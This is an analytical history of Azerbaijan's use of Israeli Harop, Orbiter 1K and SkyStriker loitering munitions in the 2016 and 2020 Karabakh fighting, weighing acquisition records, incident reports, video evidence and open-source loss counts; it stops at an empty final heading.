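# Azerbaijan's use of Israeli loitering munitions in Karabakh, 2016 and 2020

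## The conflict and the three weapons

Azerbaijan used Israeli loitering munitions against Armenian forces in two rounds of fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region of the South Caucasus. The first lasted four days in April 2016 and the second lasted 44 days in the autumn of 2020. A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that waits over an area for a target and then dives into it. Azerbaijan owned three Israeli types: the Harop from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), the Orbiter 1K from Aeronautics and the SkyStriker from Elbit Systems. Many accounts of their strikes rest on wreckage, video or official statements that do not establish which weapon was used. The size, range and delivery date of each type help narrow down which one could have hit a given target.

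### The fighting in 2016 and 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh was a mostly Armenian region of Soviet Azerbaijan, and Armenians and Azerbaijanis went to war over it as the Soviet Union collapsed. When a ceasefire stopped the war in 1994, Armenian forces held nearly all of the region and all or part of seven surrounding Azerbaijani districts. A self-proclaimed republic, which Armenians call Artsakh, governed the territory with Armenia's support, but other states still regarded it as part of Azerbaijan. Its troops fought alongside Armenia's, and "Armenian forces" here refers to both. Deadly skirmishes continued for years, and both Armenia and Azerbaijan armed themselves. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that Azerbaijan imported 8.2 times the volume of major arms that Armenia did between 2011 and 2020.

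On 2 April 2016 the skirmishing grew into the heaviest fighting since the ceasefire. Azerbaijan gained a few small pieces of ground before a truce on 5 April. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) tentatively dates the Harop's first combat use to 2016, when Armenia's defence ministry blamed one for a strike on a bus carrying volunteers.

The second round was a full-scale war. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020, and by early November its army had taken the hill town of Shusha, which overlooks the region's main city. A Russian-brokered truce ended the fighting on 10 November. Under the truce, some 2,000 Russian peacekeepers arrived and the Armenian side lost a great deal of territory, according to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. SIPRI puts the dead at about 5,700. The Armenian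 authorities kept part of Nagorno-Karabakh until September 2023, when Azerbaijan took the rest in a 24-hour assault. More than 100,000 people, over 80 percent of the ethnic Armenian residents, then fled within two weeks, according to *Israeli weapons quietly helped Azerbaijan retake Nagorno-Karabakh* (2023), an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel.

### How a loitering munition differs from a missile and from a TB2

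In IAI's own account of a Harop attack, which Watts and Bode quote, the aircraft flies by itself to a "holding area" and circles there. An operator directs it to the target area, watches the video from its camera and selects a target. The Harop tracks that target, dives and explodes on impact. The operator can also call off the attack.

The crew of an ordinary surface-to-surface missile needs a target before firing. For example, the LORA, an Israeli ballistic missile that Azerbaijan fired at a bridge in October 2020, flies to a point its crew has chosen in advance. A loitering munition can take off before anyone has found a target, and the search takes place during the flight. The distinction is not sharp, since some missiles also carry a camera and take corrections in flight, but a loitering munition differs in that it can wait in the air for an hour or more.

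The Bayraktar TB2 is the Turkish drone that drew most of the attention in 2020. Unlike a loitering munition, it releases up to four small guided munitions from a distance and returns to base to reload. Azerbaijan ordered it only in June 2020, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones*, and SIPRI counts at least five delivered before the war. A TB2 can stay overhead after a strike and film the damage, whereas a loitering munition's camera is destroyed when the warhead explodes, so its last images show the target still intact.

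Two of the Israeli types blur even this distinction because their makers offer ways to recover an unused aircraft. The Orbiter 1K has a parachute and airbag, and the SkyStriker has a recovery option. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel revolutionized Azerbaijan’s drone arsenal. Are the weapons working?*, from July 2020, points out that loitering munitions are supposed to crash, so a broken airframe in a field does not prove that anyone shot it down.

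### The three weapons compared

The best figures come from the makers' data sheets: IAI's *HAROP* (2025), Aeronautics' *Loitering Munition UAS* (2023) and Elbit Systems' *SkyStriker* (2025). IAI gives no weight, warhead or range, and Elbit gives no weight or maximum range. Watts and Bode, the trade publication FlightGlobal and the equipment lists of the open-source research site Oryx (2021) fill most of these gaps. Figures in the table with no named source are the maker's.

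| | Harop | Orbiter 1K | SkyStriker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Israel Aerospace Industries | Aeronautics | Elbit Systems |
| Weight | 135 kg, per Watts and Bode | 13 kg at take-off | No figure from Elbit |
| Warhead | 23 kg, per FlightGlobal and Oryx | Over 3 kg, fragmentation | 5 or 10 kg |
| Range | 200 km, from IAI's material as cited by Watts and Bode; 1,000 km, per Oryx | Up to 50 km; 100 km, per Oryx | 100 km, per FlightGlobal |
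| Endurance | 9 hours; 6 hours, per FlightGlobal | Up to 2 hours | 2 hours with the 5 kg warhead, 1 hour with the 10 kg one |
| Sensors | Electro-optical and infrared seeker | Stabilised daylight and infrared camera | Daylight and infrared seeker on a gimbal |
| Launch | Canister on a truck or ship | Pneumatic catapult | Ground vehicle or aircraft, per FlightGlobal |
| Intended targets | Air defences, tanks, command posts, supply depots, uncrewed boats | Unarmoured vehicles and people | Whatever the operator designates; Watts and Bode class it as anti-armour |

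The two ranges for the Harop probably measure different things. Oryx's 1,000 km looks like the distance the Harop can fly before its fuel runs out, since six hours at 170 km/h covers about that distance. IAI's 200 km may be how far the control station can reach it by ordinary radio. FlightGlobal also describes a satellite link, which would extend that reach. IAI's product page no longer gives a range. The difference hardly matters for Karabakh, because the enclave that Azerbaijan took in 2023 covered only 4,400 square kilometres, and 200 km is more than enough to cross it.

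Other entries in the table are less certain than they look. Fenix Insight's *Harop*, an entry in a munitions database, lists a 15.2 kg warhead, while FlightGlobal and Oryx list 23 kg. The Harop's listed weight of 135 kg comes from a US Army training database, but FlightGlobal gives the same weight for the Harpy, the older radar-hunting weapon from which IAI developed the Harop. The Harop's sensors are also in some doubt. IAI advertises only a camera seeker, but Watts and Bode classify the weapon as an anti-radiation system, which steers toward a radar's emissions, and cite analysts who describe it that way.

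For the Orbiter 1K, the 50 km range given by its maker, Aeronautics, is more credible than the 100 km in Oryx's list, although Gettinger (2023) also gives 100 km in a comparative table of such weapons. Aeronautics now sells what appears to be the same design under the name Orbiter 2 LM, with the same 13 kg take-off weight and an endurance of up to 2.5 hours. The Jerusalem Post gives the SkyStriker a range of 20 km, which is almost certainly a misreading of Elbit's data sheet, where 20 km is the distance the aircraft covers in its first ten minutes.

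The Orbiter 1K is much smaller than the other two. It weighs about a tenth as much as a Harop, and its maker markets it for use against people and unarmoured vehicles, so a wrecked tank or heavy air-defence launcher is weak evidence that an Orbiter 1K was used. Damage alone is much less useful for telling a Harop from a SkyStriker with the larger warhead.

### How Azerbaijan acquired them

Israel became Azerbaijan's main arms supplier only in the second half of the 2010s. SIPRI estimates that Israel supplied 27 percent of Azerbaijan's major arms imports in 2011–20, but 69 percent in 2016–20. Azerbaijan received 17 percent of Israel's major arms exports in those last five years. President Ilham Aliyev said in 2016 that his country had spent $5 billion on Israeli military equipment. SIPRI considers the public record good enough to establish which types of arms Israel supplied, but poor on the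 quantities.

SIPRI dates the first Harop deliveries to around 2015. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Drone Databook, a survey by a research centre at Bard College, gives 2011. SIPRI's date is safer because the Databook also gives 2011 for Azerbaijan's acquisition of the Orbiter 1K, a weapon that Gettinger says was introduced in 2015. This suggests that the survey's 2011 refers to something other than delivery. The Databook is the only available source for the number of Harops, which it puts at 50.

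The best lead on the Orbiter 1K is an entry in ExitArms, a database of companies that supply arms to countries at war. It records an order for 100 loitering munitions in 2016, with deliveries from 2016 to 2020 and an Azerbaijani firm, Azad Systems, as co-producer. These are most likely Orbiter 1Ks, since Azad builds Aeronautics' drones under licence. Aeronautics told FlightGlobal that it had orders for "hundreds" of the type but declined to name the customers. The Jerusalem Post mentions further reported sales to Azerbaijan in February 2019, after Israel suspended an export licence in a 2017 dispute.

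The SkyStriker was the last of the three to appear and could not have been used in April 2016. IsraelDefense's *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker* (2017) reported that Elbit first showed it at the Paris Air Show in June 2017. The Databook dates Azerbaijan's purchase to 2018 and gives a total of 100. In January 2019 an Azerbaijani defence website published photographs of about ten of them and called Azerbaijan the first foreign customer, The Jerusalem Post reported at the time. Shephard Media's *Elbit Systems wins $95 million contract for SkyStriker loitering munitions*, which covers a later deal, lists a unit price of $105,000. At that price, 100 SkyStrikers would cost about $10.5 million, excluding launchers, training and support.

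All of these totals come from researchers' databases, and the parties to the sales have done little to confirm them. Israel generally reports its arms exports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, but SIPRI found that it had left out every export of major arms to Azerbaijan. Israel's foreign and defence ministries declined to discuss the use of Israeli weapons in Karabakh when the Associated Press asked in 2023, and IAI declined to discuss its combat drones. Egozi reports in *Azerbaijan Buys Elbit’s SkyStriker* that Elbit refused to comment on the contract. Yet all three companies advertise these weapons as proven in combat, without naming the war.

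Azerbaijani officials have been far more open. In 2016 the defence minister called a combat drone from Aeronautics "a nightmare for the Armenian army", and in 2020 the presidential adviser Hikmet Hajiyev praised the Harop's performance. In 2023 Azerbaijan's ambassador to Israel told the Associated Press, "We're not hiding it", referring to military cooperation in general.

Scharaf and Yaron (2023), reporters for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, counted 92 landings over seven years by cargo planes of Azerbaijan's Silk Way Airlines at Ovda, the only airfield from which Israel allows explosives to leave by air. The flights clustered in mid-2016, late 2020 and late 2021, all periods of fighting, according to The New Arab's summary of the data. This is good evidence of wartime resupply, but flight-tracking data does not show what the planes carried, so it cannot date the delivery of any particular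 weapon.

### Local versions and the position in 2026

Azad Systems is a joint venture between Aeronautics and the Azerbaijani defence ministry. Mitzer and Oliemans, who write for Oryx, date the agreement to 2009, and the Middle East Institute dates the venture to March 2011. It first made reconnaissance drones and later the Orbiter 1K, reportedly with about 30 percent local content. Mitzer and Oliemans list two Azerbaijani-made versions of that weapon, the Zarba-K and the İti Qovan. Mitzer (2022) includes the Zarba-K among the loitering munitions that Azerbaijan used in 2020, along with the three Israeli types and the Turkish Kargu. But the Azerbaijani outlet Azernews treats Zarba-K as the local name for the Orbiter 1K, so a report of an "Orbiter 1K" strike may concern an aircraft made in either country. According to Oryx's list, the Harop, SkyStriker, Orbiter 1K and Zarba-K belonged to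 the State Border Service, while the air force flew the TB2.

Azerbaijan has since set up separate Unmanned Systems Troops, probably within the air force, according to Vesti.az's July 2026 summary of a Geopolitical Monitor article. The summary also reported that the defence budget had grown from about $2.24 billion in 2020 to a planned $5.1 billion in 2026. It lists the İti Qovan, a domestic design, among recent additions, and the larger Turkish Akıncı drone as in service alongside the TB2. Israeli weapons also remain prominent. *Baku 2025*, by the Armenian research centre RCDS, describes a display that included the Harop, the SkyStriker and the Hero-120, another Israeli loitering munition, which had recently entered Azerbaijani service. IsraelInfo's *Мерси, Баку* (2026), a Russian-language Israeli article on the sixth anniversary of the 2020 offensive, describes the relationship between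 the two countries as now almost public. Three days earlier, Azerbaijan's representative had stayed in his seat when dozens of diplomats walked out of Benjamin Netanyahu's speech at the UN. His decision drew furious criticism from several newspapers in Turkey, Azerbaijan's closest ally.

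## The bus strike and other incidents, April 2016 to July 2020

### The bus strike of 4 April 2016

On the third day of the April 2016 fighting, an explosion hit a bus taking Armenian volunteers to Martakert, in the north of Nagorno-Karabakh. That evening, Artsrun Hovhannisyan, the spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry, blamed an Azerbaijani "combat drone". The Armenian news site PanARMENIAN reported his statement in *At least 5 volunteers killed as Azeri drone hits Armenian bus* (2016), but did not specify the type of drone. According to Watts and Bode, he also told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that the drone was a Harop.

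The filmed evidence is a 37-second clip of a drone over Karabakh, recorded that day by Karen Chilingaryan, a cameraman for the Armenian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. In the clip, which accompanied RFE/RL's *Nagorno-Karabakh Witnesses Debut Of 'Kamikaze Drone'*, the drone flies past with a whine and dives behind the crest of a hill. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reports that a loud explosion follows.

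The aircraft in the film was almost certainly a Harop. Peck recognised it by its distinctive shape, and RFE/RL cited unnamed military observers who thought a Harop likely, though neither said which features identified it. The alternatives are unlikely because the SkyStriker had not yet appeared and, in June 2017, an Azerbaijani official said the Orbiter 1K was still some months from finishing its tests. IAI had also announced in 2015 that it was flight-testing the Harop for an undisclosed customer, and on 6 April 2016 the defence publisher IHS Jane's concluded that the customer now appeared to be Azerbaijan.

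It is less certain that this Harop hit the bus. The hill hides the impact, so the film shows neither the vehicle nor any casualties. RFE/RL gave the location only as the enclave, with no time of day, and reported the ministry's statement about the bus without claiming that the film showed the same attack. Two years later its reporters were less careful and wrote that the drone in the partial video had dived into the bus. Chilingaryan could have filmed a different attack, since both sides describe several Harop strikes that week. Artillery shells were also falling near vehicles, and three had landed within about 55 metres of a car carrying journalists earlier the same day. Harop fragments from the bus would settle the matter, but the reports from that week mention none. The ministry's account is still the most likely, because the date, the weapon and the explosion all fit it.

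Reported death tolls vary mainly because they were counted at different times. On the first night, Hovhannisyan's ministry reported five dead, some of them village chiefs. On 8 April, PanARMENIAN's *Baku used drones not previously known to be in its arsenal* (2016) relayed a EurasiaNet article that gave the toll as "five or six". The ministry had already raised its figure to seven by then, and nearly every later account repeats that number. Seven may be one too low, because *Karabakh* (Garibov, 2016), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reported seven dead and several wounded, one of whom died in hospital on 21 April.

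Accounts of who died have also varied. Garibov describes the dead as volunteers from Armenia's Sisian region on their way to the battlefield. EurasiaNet called the passengers soldiers, as did some news reports a year later.

### Other Harop attacks in April 2016

The fullest count of the other strikes comes from the University of Southern California's Institute of Armenian Studies (2017), which lists more than half a dozen Harop attacks on Armenian forces and civilian infrastructure during the April fighting. It reports that three of them killed at least eleven people: nine volunteers, a military driver and a logistics officer. The institute gives no sources for these figures and does not say how many people died in each attack. If all nine volunteers were on the bus, the toll there was higher than even Garibov's account implies.

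Azerbaijani sources gave a similar number of strikes. Garibov repeats an unofficial claim of six accurate Harop "shots", which must mean six aircraft. The targets were a 2S3 Akatsiya (a Soviet-designed self-propelled howitzer), air-defence units, a place where soldiers were assembling and the runway of a military airbase. The list includes no command posts, although IAI offers the Harop for use against them. Garibov's citation for the claim is dated 20 February, six weeks before the fighting, so at least the date is wrong.

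Azerbaijan had reason to talk about these attacks because it wanted to advertise a new weapon, and Armenia because it wanted to embarrass Israel, to which it protested sharply that month. Given these different motives, their rough agreement on the number is some evidence that Azerbaijan used at least six Harops, but much weaker evidence for any particular target. No published film or wreckage accompanies the claims about the howitzer, the air defences or the runway. The runway would also have been an odd target, because engineers could quickly fill the hole left by a Harop's warhead.

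Armenian claims of Harops shot down are even less well supported. The USC Institute mentions "several" that fell to ground fire, again without a source. The Armenian side's tally of downed Azerbaijani drones rose from seven on 4 April to eleven a day later, but it did not separate Harops from reconnaissance aircraft. Azerbaijan admitted losing one drone. Garibov, who gives the Armenian claim as ten, found photographs or video for only two, and PanARMENIAN counted three. The only wreck with a published identification was a ThunderB, an Israeli surveillance drone that the Karabakh forces shot down on 2 April and then photographed. The tallies were unreliable in other ways too, as the number of Azerbaijani tanks that the Armenian side claimed to have destroyed fell from 29 to 26 overnight.

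### The Aeronautics case

On 13 August 2017 the newspaper Maariv reported that Israel's defence ministry had received a complaint about Aeronautics, the Israeli maker of the Orbiter 1K. According to the USC Institute's summary of the article, the complaint came from two employees, one recently sacked and the other apparently about to leave. They alleged that the company had punished them for refusing to attack Armenian forces.

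Armenpress' *Azerbaijan asked Israeli company to demonstrate drone on Armenian military posts*, which draws on Haaretz, describes the alleged incident. A team from Aeronautics had gone to Azerbaijan to close a sale of the Orbiter 1K. Its Azerbaijani hosts asked it to fly the aircraft, armed with explosives, at an Armenian army position. The two operators refused, even when the Azerbaijanis threatened them. Senior company representatives then armed and flew the aircraft themselves. They missed, and one aircraft came down about 100 metres from the position without causing damage. In The Times of Israel's version, reproduced in Armenpress' *Israel launches criminal investigation into dronemaker suspected of bombing Armenian military posts*, the operators' own superiors made the threats.

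No film or wreckage of the attack is public. The closest thing to outside evidence is an interview with Colonel Armen Gyozalian, who commanded a unit in north-eastern Karabakh, in the Armenian defence ministry's weekly Hay Zinvor. He said a suicide drone had hit one of his frontline positions on 7 July, according to Al Bawaba's *Israeli Company Suspended After Live Suicide Drone Test Against Armenia* (2017). Two soldiers were lightly wounded, and no equipment was damaged. The interview appeared in the issue of 2–8 August, before Maariv published its story, so the colonel cannot have shaped his account to fit the leaked complaint.

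But he does not mention Aeronautics in any of the reports. Journalists linked the two accounts. OC Media's *Israeli defence firm accused of drone strike on Armenia* set them side by side, and later articles treated them as a single event. The link is plausible, since both concern a small attack drone in July 2017. The accounts appear to conflict because one describes a miss and the other a hit, but this does not rule out the link. The complaint involved two aircraft and gave the distance of 100 metres for only one, so the other could have caused the injuries.

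Aeronautics said that it had "never carried out demonstrations on live targets" and that the purchaser alone had carried out "the operational action", on its own responsibility. Al Bawaba took this as a denial that the event happened, but the second statement reads more like an admission that somebody flew an attack. If so, the dispute is over who flew it. The USC Institute points out that the company advertised a division that ran missions for customers around the world, though that does not show that its staff flew this attack.

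The demonstration cannot have taken place in October 2017, the date Watts and Bode give, because Maariv had reported the complaint in August. The mistake probably arose because nobody updated the phrase "last month", which in August had meant July. The Times of Israel's article of November 2017 still placed the demonstration "sometime last month", and by August 2018 the newspaper's text had changed this to October 2017. PanARMENIAN's version of that text, *Israeli drone firm faces charges for 'bombing Armenians for Azerbaijan'* (2018), contains both the October date and the injuries of 7 July. Watts and Bode cite The War Zone's *Israeli Company Allegedly Flew A Suicide Drone On A Real Combat Mission*, which repeats the October date. The article notes that the investigation had begun a month before the supposed attack, and suggests that Aeronautics might have obtained a permit under false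 pretences. No such explanation is needed, because the demonstration took place in July, before the investigation began.

In late August 2017 the Israeli defence ministry suspended Aeronautics' licence to export the Orbiter 1K to "a significant customer". The company told the stock exchange that the contract was worth $20 million over two years. It did not name the customer, which Israeli media identified as Azerbaijan. The Times of Israel learned from a gag order, approved by a court in November, that the company had been under investigation since at least 4 September. Israeli law requires a permit for any demonstration against real targets. The authorities seldom grant one, and approval was especially unlikely here because Israel does not regard Armenia as an enemy.

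On 29 August 2018 the Justice Ministry told the company and ten of its employees, including the chief executive, Amos Matan, that it intended to charge them, subject to a hearing. The suspected offences were aggravated fraud and breaches of the export-control law. The headline of RFE/RL's *Israel Accuses Drone Maker Of Bombing Armenian Soldiers At Azeri Request* (2018) goes further than the ministry did. The article explains that the ministry's statement mentioned neither Azerbaijan nor Nagorno-Karabakh, and that those details came from the leaked complaint.

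In February 2019 the ministry let Aeronautics resume sales to the same customer but temporarily suspended Matan and two colleagues from export work, according to Globes' *Defense Ministry re-approves Aeronautics UAV exports* (2019). Prosecutors did not indict the company and three senior officials until 29 December 2021, in the magistrate's court at Rishon Lezion. Armenpress' *Charges pressed against Israeli company and its senior employees which used drones*, again citing Haaretz, mentions only violations of the export law among the new charges. Prosecutors may have dropped the fraud allegation, but another gag order covers the details.

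The two sides had already agreed in principle on a plea bargain with a fine and community service, but the company's objections to some of the terms delayed it, according to Globes' *Attorney General indicts Aeronautics* (2021). Globes' sources also said the attorney general feared diplomatic harm from a trial, at which the company planned to call foreign witnesses to support a claim of selective enforcement. Rafael, the state-owned arms company that had since bought half of Aeronautics, said the events took place long before the purchase and involved none of the current officers.

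No verdict or completed plea bargain appears to have become public by December 2026, though the case may have ended without public notice because of the gag order. The indictment shows that prosecutors thought they could prove an export offence, but it does not publicly establish that Aeronautics staff flew the aircraft or carried out the attack of 7 July.

### The wreckage of July 2020

Between the Aeronautics affair and the 2020 war, there were few reports of Israeli attack drones, and they gave little detail. In 2019 Nir Dvori of Israel's Channel 12 reported that Armenia had shot down an Azerbaijani attack drone and only later learned that Aeronautics had designed it. The Jerusalem Post's *A-G indicts Aeronautics drone-maker, case details under gag order* mentions his report but gives no model, place or photograph.

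The physical evidence is better for July 2020, when Armenian and Azerbaijani troops clashed on their countries' border, outside Karabakh. Fighting began on 12 July, and each side then accused the other daily of firing small arms, mortars and artillery. On 21 July Armenia displayed the remains of several drones at a military aviation university in Yerevan. The defence ministry's press secretary, Shushan Stepanyan, then published photographs and described the aircraft as Azerbaijani drones that Armenian units had shot down "in recent days".

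Ripley's *Armenia claims Azerbaijani UAV kills*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, lists the aircraft in the photographs as one ThunderB, two Orbiter 3s and one Hermes 200. All are Israeli-made, but none is among the 24 loitering munitions in Watts and Bode's catalogue. The Orbiter 3 is easy to confuse with the Orbiter 1K, which has the same maker and a similar name, but it is a reconnaissance aircraft with no warhead.

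The four displayed wrecks are evidence that four drones were lost, but they do not support a claim attributed to an Armenian general that his side had destroyed more than a dozen strike drones. The claim is hard to trace to a published statement, so it is unclear which types of drone he meant or what period he was counting. Armenia may have recovered only some of the aircraft it brought down, and a loitering munition leaves little to display if its warhead explodes. But a Harop or an Orbiter 1K shot down before its dive could leave recognisable pieces, and Armenia had good reason to show them because it had protested over Israeli arms sales since 2016.

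Both defence ministries also released drone footage of attacks on troop positions during the July clashes, but it does not show which weapon hit the positions. Watts and Bode list the two Orbiter 3s as Armenian claims from the autumn war, but they cite Ripley's July article, which was published about two months before that war began.

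## What videos, loss counts and official tallies show about 2020

### Strikes on air-defence sites

The best-documented Harop strikes of 2020 were on the S-300, a Soviet-designed long-range air-defence system with separate radars and missile launchers. One Armenian battery stood near Stepanakert, Karabakh's main city. In RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, Jack Watling and Sidharth Kaushal single out the Harop's role in a strike on an S-300 site at Shushakend, a village just outside the city. They wrote during the war and gave no evidence that Harops were involved. In *RETEX*, a later open-source study of the air war, the French historian Grasser also attributes an attack on the Stepanakert battery, probably the same site, to Harops. He reports that the attack knocked out the whole site and killed some of the operators, but he dates it to 9 October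 in one passage and to 6–8 October in another.

The identification is firmer at Kaghnut, in Armenia itself. Grasser reproduces a video frame of a Harop about to hit a launcher there. He dates the attack to 15 October, but the open-source intelligence site T-Intelligence reports that Azerbaijan had released videos from Kaghnut five days earlier. Either his date is wrong or there were two attacks. The videos show two radars, one still turning, and a launcher being destroyed, but Grasser believes the battery could still function afterwards.

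Another strike on an S-300 site, in the Armenian province of Syunik, probably involved no loitering munition. T-Intelligence dates it to 17 September, which must be a mistake for 17 October, because the war began on 27 September and T-Intelligence published the location on 18 October. It judged from the size of the blast that the weapon was possibly a LORA ballistic missile. Grasser attributes the strike to long-range guided rockets, with a TB2 overhead to direct and film them. His version is more likely because he describes hits across the whole S-300 site, which suggests a salvo. Both weapons carry a much larger warhead than a Harop.

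President Aliyev claimed that Azerbaijan had destroyed seven S-300 launchers, two guidance stations and one radar, according to CSIS, which warned that the numbers might be exaggerated. Images collected by Oryx support most of this claim. They show five destroyed launchers, two guidance radars and five surveillance radars, which is more radars than Aliyev claimed. Oryx attributes three of the launchers, both guidance radars and three of the surveillance radars to loitering munitions.

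The Tor, a modern short-range system that Armenia had bought from Russia, was a harder target. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) describes how Azerbaijan destroyed one near the end of the fighting. A drone watched the vehicle from a safe distance until the crew folded its antenna and drove into a garage. Several loitering munitions then hit it while it could not defend itself. Grasser identifies the watching drone as a TB2 and places the attack west of Stepanakert around 9 November. Neither source names the type of loitering munition. Oryx lists two destroyed Tors and attributes both losses to loitering munitions, while Hecht mentions only one.

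### Decoys, older missiles and jamming

Azerbaijan used bait to find some of the air defences. It converted An-2s, old Soviet-designed biplanes, to remote control and flew them over Armenian lines. Air-defence crews that fired at them gave away their positions and drew strikes. Grasser reports that Azerbaijan did this twice, eight days apart, and it worked both times. He does not know how Azerbaijan traced the missiles back to their launchers, but suggests that it used an Israeli radar built to locate enemy artillery. Oryx lists 11 destroyed An-2s and describes them as attack aircraft as well as bait.

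Armenia also used decoys, and Whelan, a British air force officer, points out in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War* that it placed them right beside its real systems. This might confuse the pilot of a fast jet, but a drone operator has time to compare the two. Even so, Oryx lists two mock-ups of the Osa, a short-range missile system, that loitering munitions destroyed, so the decoys apparently worked at least twice.

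Most of Armenia's missiles could do little against small drones. Hecht explains that the short-range Osa and Strela-10 could not reach a TB2 when it released its munitions from up to 8 km away. The radars of the longer-range Kub, Krug and S-300 were tuned to larger and faster aircraft to avoid false alarms from things such as birds, so they effectively could not detect the drones. Only the Tor posed a serious threat, and Armenia had just four according to Grasser, or six according to Hecht. Whelan adds that the different systems did not share radar data, so Azerbaijan could destroy them one by one.

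This account fits the TB2 better than loitering munitions, which must fly up to their target and so come within range of even ordinary anti-aircraft guns. Hecht notes that the TB2 was Azerbaijan's only new drone since the July clashes. He infers that Armenian defences may have coped reasonably well with loitering munitions until then, or that Azerbaijan had used so few that Armenia became complacent. The Harop's small size and low approach, which Grasser emphasises, help explain how it still reached the S-300s.

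Jamming helped the Armenian forces only briefly. CSIS reports that the Russian-supplied Polye-21 disrupted Azerbaijani drones for four days. Another Russian system, the Repellent-1, failed to protect the S-300s. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said that some equipment had not worked. He did not name it, but Whelan takes him to mean the Repellent-1.

Whelan also credits much of Azerbaijan's success to its jamming, especially with the Turkish Koral system. Jamming might explain why some Armenian crews in the videos did not fire even though their radars were running. But the evidence that Azerbaijan used the Koral is second-hand, and the limits of the old radars could also explain why the crews did not fire.

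### How Oryx counts losses

Oryx lists a piece of equipment only if a photograph or video shows its loss, and it links each entry to the image. It lists 1,676 Armenian items, including 844 destroyed and 796 captured, and 243 Azerbaijani items, including 139 destroyed. Actual losses were certainly higher. The list leaves out portable anti-aircraft missiles, anti-tank missiles and loitering munitions, so it cannot show how many Harops, Orbiter 1Ks or SkyStrikers Azerbaijan used or lost. It includes the An-2s but does not count them in the total.

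The list's main bias comes from the source of the footage. Drones, unlike most ground weapons, film their own attacks, as Hecht notes, and Azerbaijan released footage only of its successes. The list therefore gives a good minimum for what drones destroyed, but it probably exaggerates their share of the damage and makes Azerbaijan's losses look lighter than they were.

Hecht, an Israeli military analyst, used the October 2021 version of the list to test the popular belief that drones had won the war. He compared it with the total Aliyev announced on 1 December 2020 for destroyed Armenian equipment. The images covered nearly 60 percent of that total, and drones had destroyed 75 percent of the items shown. Drones therefore destroyed at least 563 items, almost 45 percent of Aliyev's total.

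The 563 items average only about 13 a day over 44 days. If drones also caused 75 percent of the losses for which no image exists, the rate rises to 22 a day. That is probably too high, because drones are less likely to have caused the losses without images. Hecht thinks the 563 may be nearly all the losses to drones. The strikes were also unevenly spread. Azerbaijan released no new strike videos on 14 of the days, and if it made no strikes on those days, the confirmed average for the other 30 would be about 19 a day.

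Artillery made up 38 percent of the items drones destroyed, trucks 28 percent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22 percent. Hecht concludes that most drone strikes fell behind the front line, on guns, reserves and supplies. This matches what Watling and Kaushal saw during the war, when Azerbaijan was losing mainly the troops who led its attacks, while Armenian losses were spread deep into the rear.

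### Which weapon made the strike

Oryx labels many of the losses with the weapon used, but it does not distinguish between types of loitering munition. The labels in its current list add up to the following totals for destroyed Armenian equipment.

| Target | Labelled "loitering munition" | Labelled "TB2" |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks and other armoured vehicles | 15 | 114 |
| Artillery, rocket launchers and mortars | 15 | 209 |
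| Air-defence missiles, guns and radars | 18 | 26 |
| Trucks and other vehicles | 22 | 182 |
| Jammers | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 532 |

The split between TB2 and loitering munition losses is less reliable than it looks. Hecht reports that TB2s filmed the vast majority of the strike videos Azerbaijan released, including some of strikes by loitering munitions. When a video shows only an explosion from above, the TB2 may have fired the weapon or only filmed the strike. Loitering munitions therefore probably caused some of the 532 losses listed under the TB2. The total of 70 for loitering munitions is best read as a rough minimum, and Hecht's 563 cannot be divided between the weapons with any confidence.

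Still, air-defence systems make up about a quarter of the losses labelled "loitering munition" but only a twentieth of those labelled "TB2", a difference too large to dismiss. This supports Grasser's view that Azerbaijan saved its Harops for sensitive targets and used them to clear the way for the TB2s, which seem to have stayed out of central Karabakh until the defences there fell. He adds that Harops were almost absent from the front line. Yet loitering munitions of some kind destroyed at least 13 tanks, and Grasser describes "suicide drones" attacking a tank and a convoy of reinforcements at the start of the war. Those could have been SkyStrikers or, for the trucks, Orbiter 1Ks.

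The Harop is the only one of the three types with strong evidence of use in 2020. Axios' *Azerbaijan using Israeli “kamikaze drones” in Nagorno-Karabakh clashes* (2020) quotes the presidential adviser Hikmet Hajiyev, who said within days of the first attacks that Harops had "proved themselves very effective" and offered "hats off" to their designers. Petrosyan's *Azerbaijan Using Israeli “kamikaze drones” in Karabakh* relayed the second remark to Armenian readers.

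A week or so later, on 8 October, Hajiyev posted photographs of a wreck that he described as an Armenian "kamikaze" drone shot down by Azerbaijan. VOA's *Whose Drone Is It Anyway?* compared them with pictures of a Harop and found the same front probe, central panel and body shape. The wreck looked nothing like the drones Armenia was known to use. It was almost certainly one of Azerbaijan's own Harops, though it is unclear what brought it down.

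Other evidence for the Harop is weaker. PanARMENIAN's *Karabakh shoots down one more Harop drone* (2020) reported on 26 October that the Armenian side had shot down several and that at least two more had crashed in Iran, which borders the southern battlefield. It included no photographs and did not explain the crashes. In 2021, TWZ (The War Zone) published a night video said to show a Harop diving almost vertically onto an Armenian outpost, with its engine wailing. Azerbaijan's border guards released at least two short propaganda clips of that sound during the war.

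The main evidence that Azerbaijan used the Orbiter 1K is still Mitzer's list of the weapons used in 2020, and no source appears to link the munition to a particular strike. The evidence for the SkyStriker is just as weak. CSIS and Grasser list it in Azerbaijan's arsenal but do not link it to any attack. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh*, an article in Small Wars Journal, includes a SkyStriker among the drones that Armenia shot down or captured in July 2020, but the wrecks that Armenia displayed that month did not include one. Azerbaijan probably used both types, since it had bought them for this kind of war, but the public record does not show what they hit.

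### The two sides' tallies

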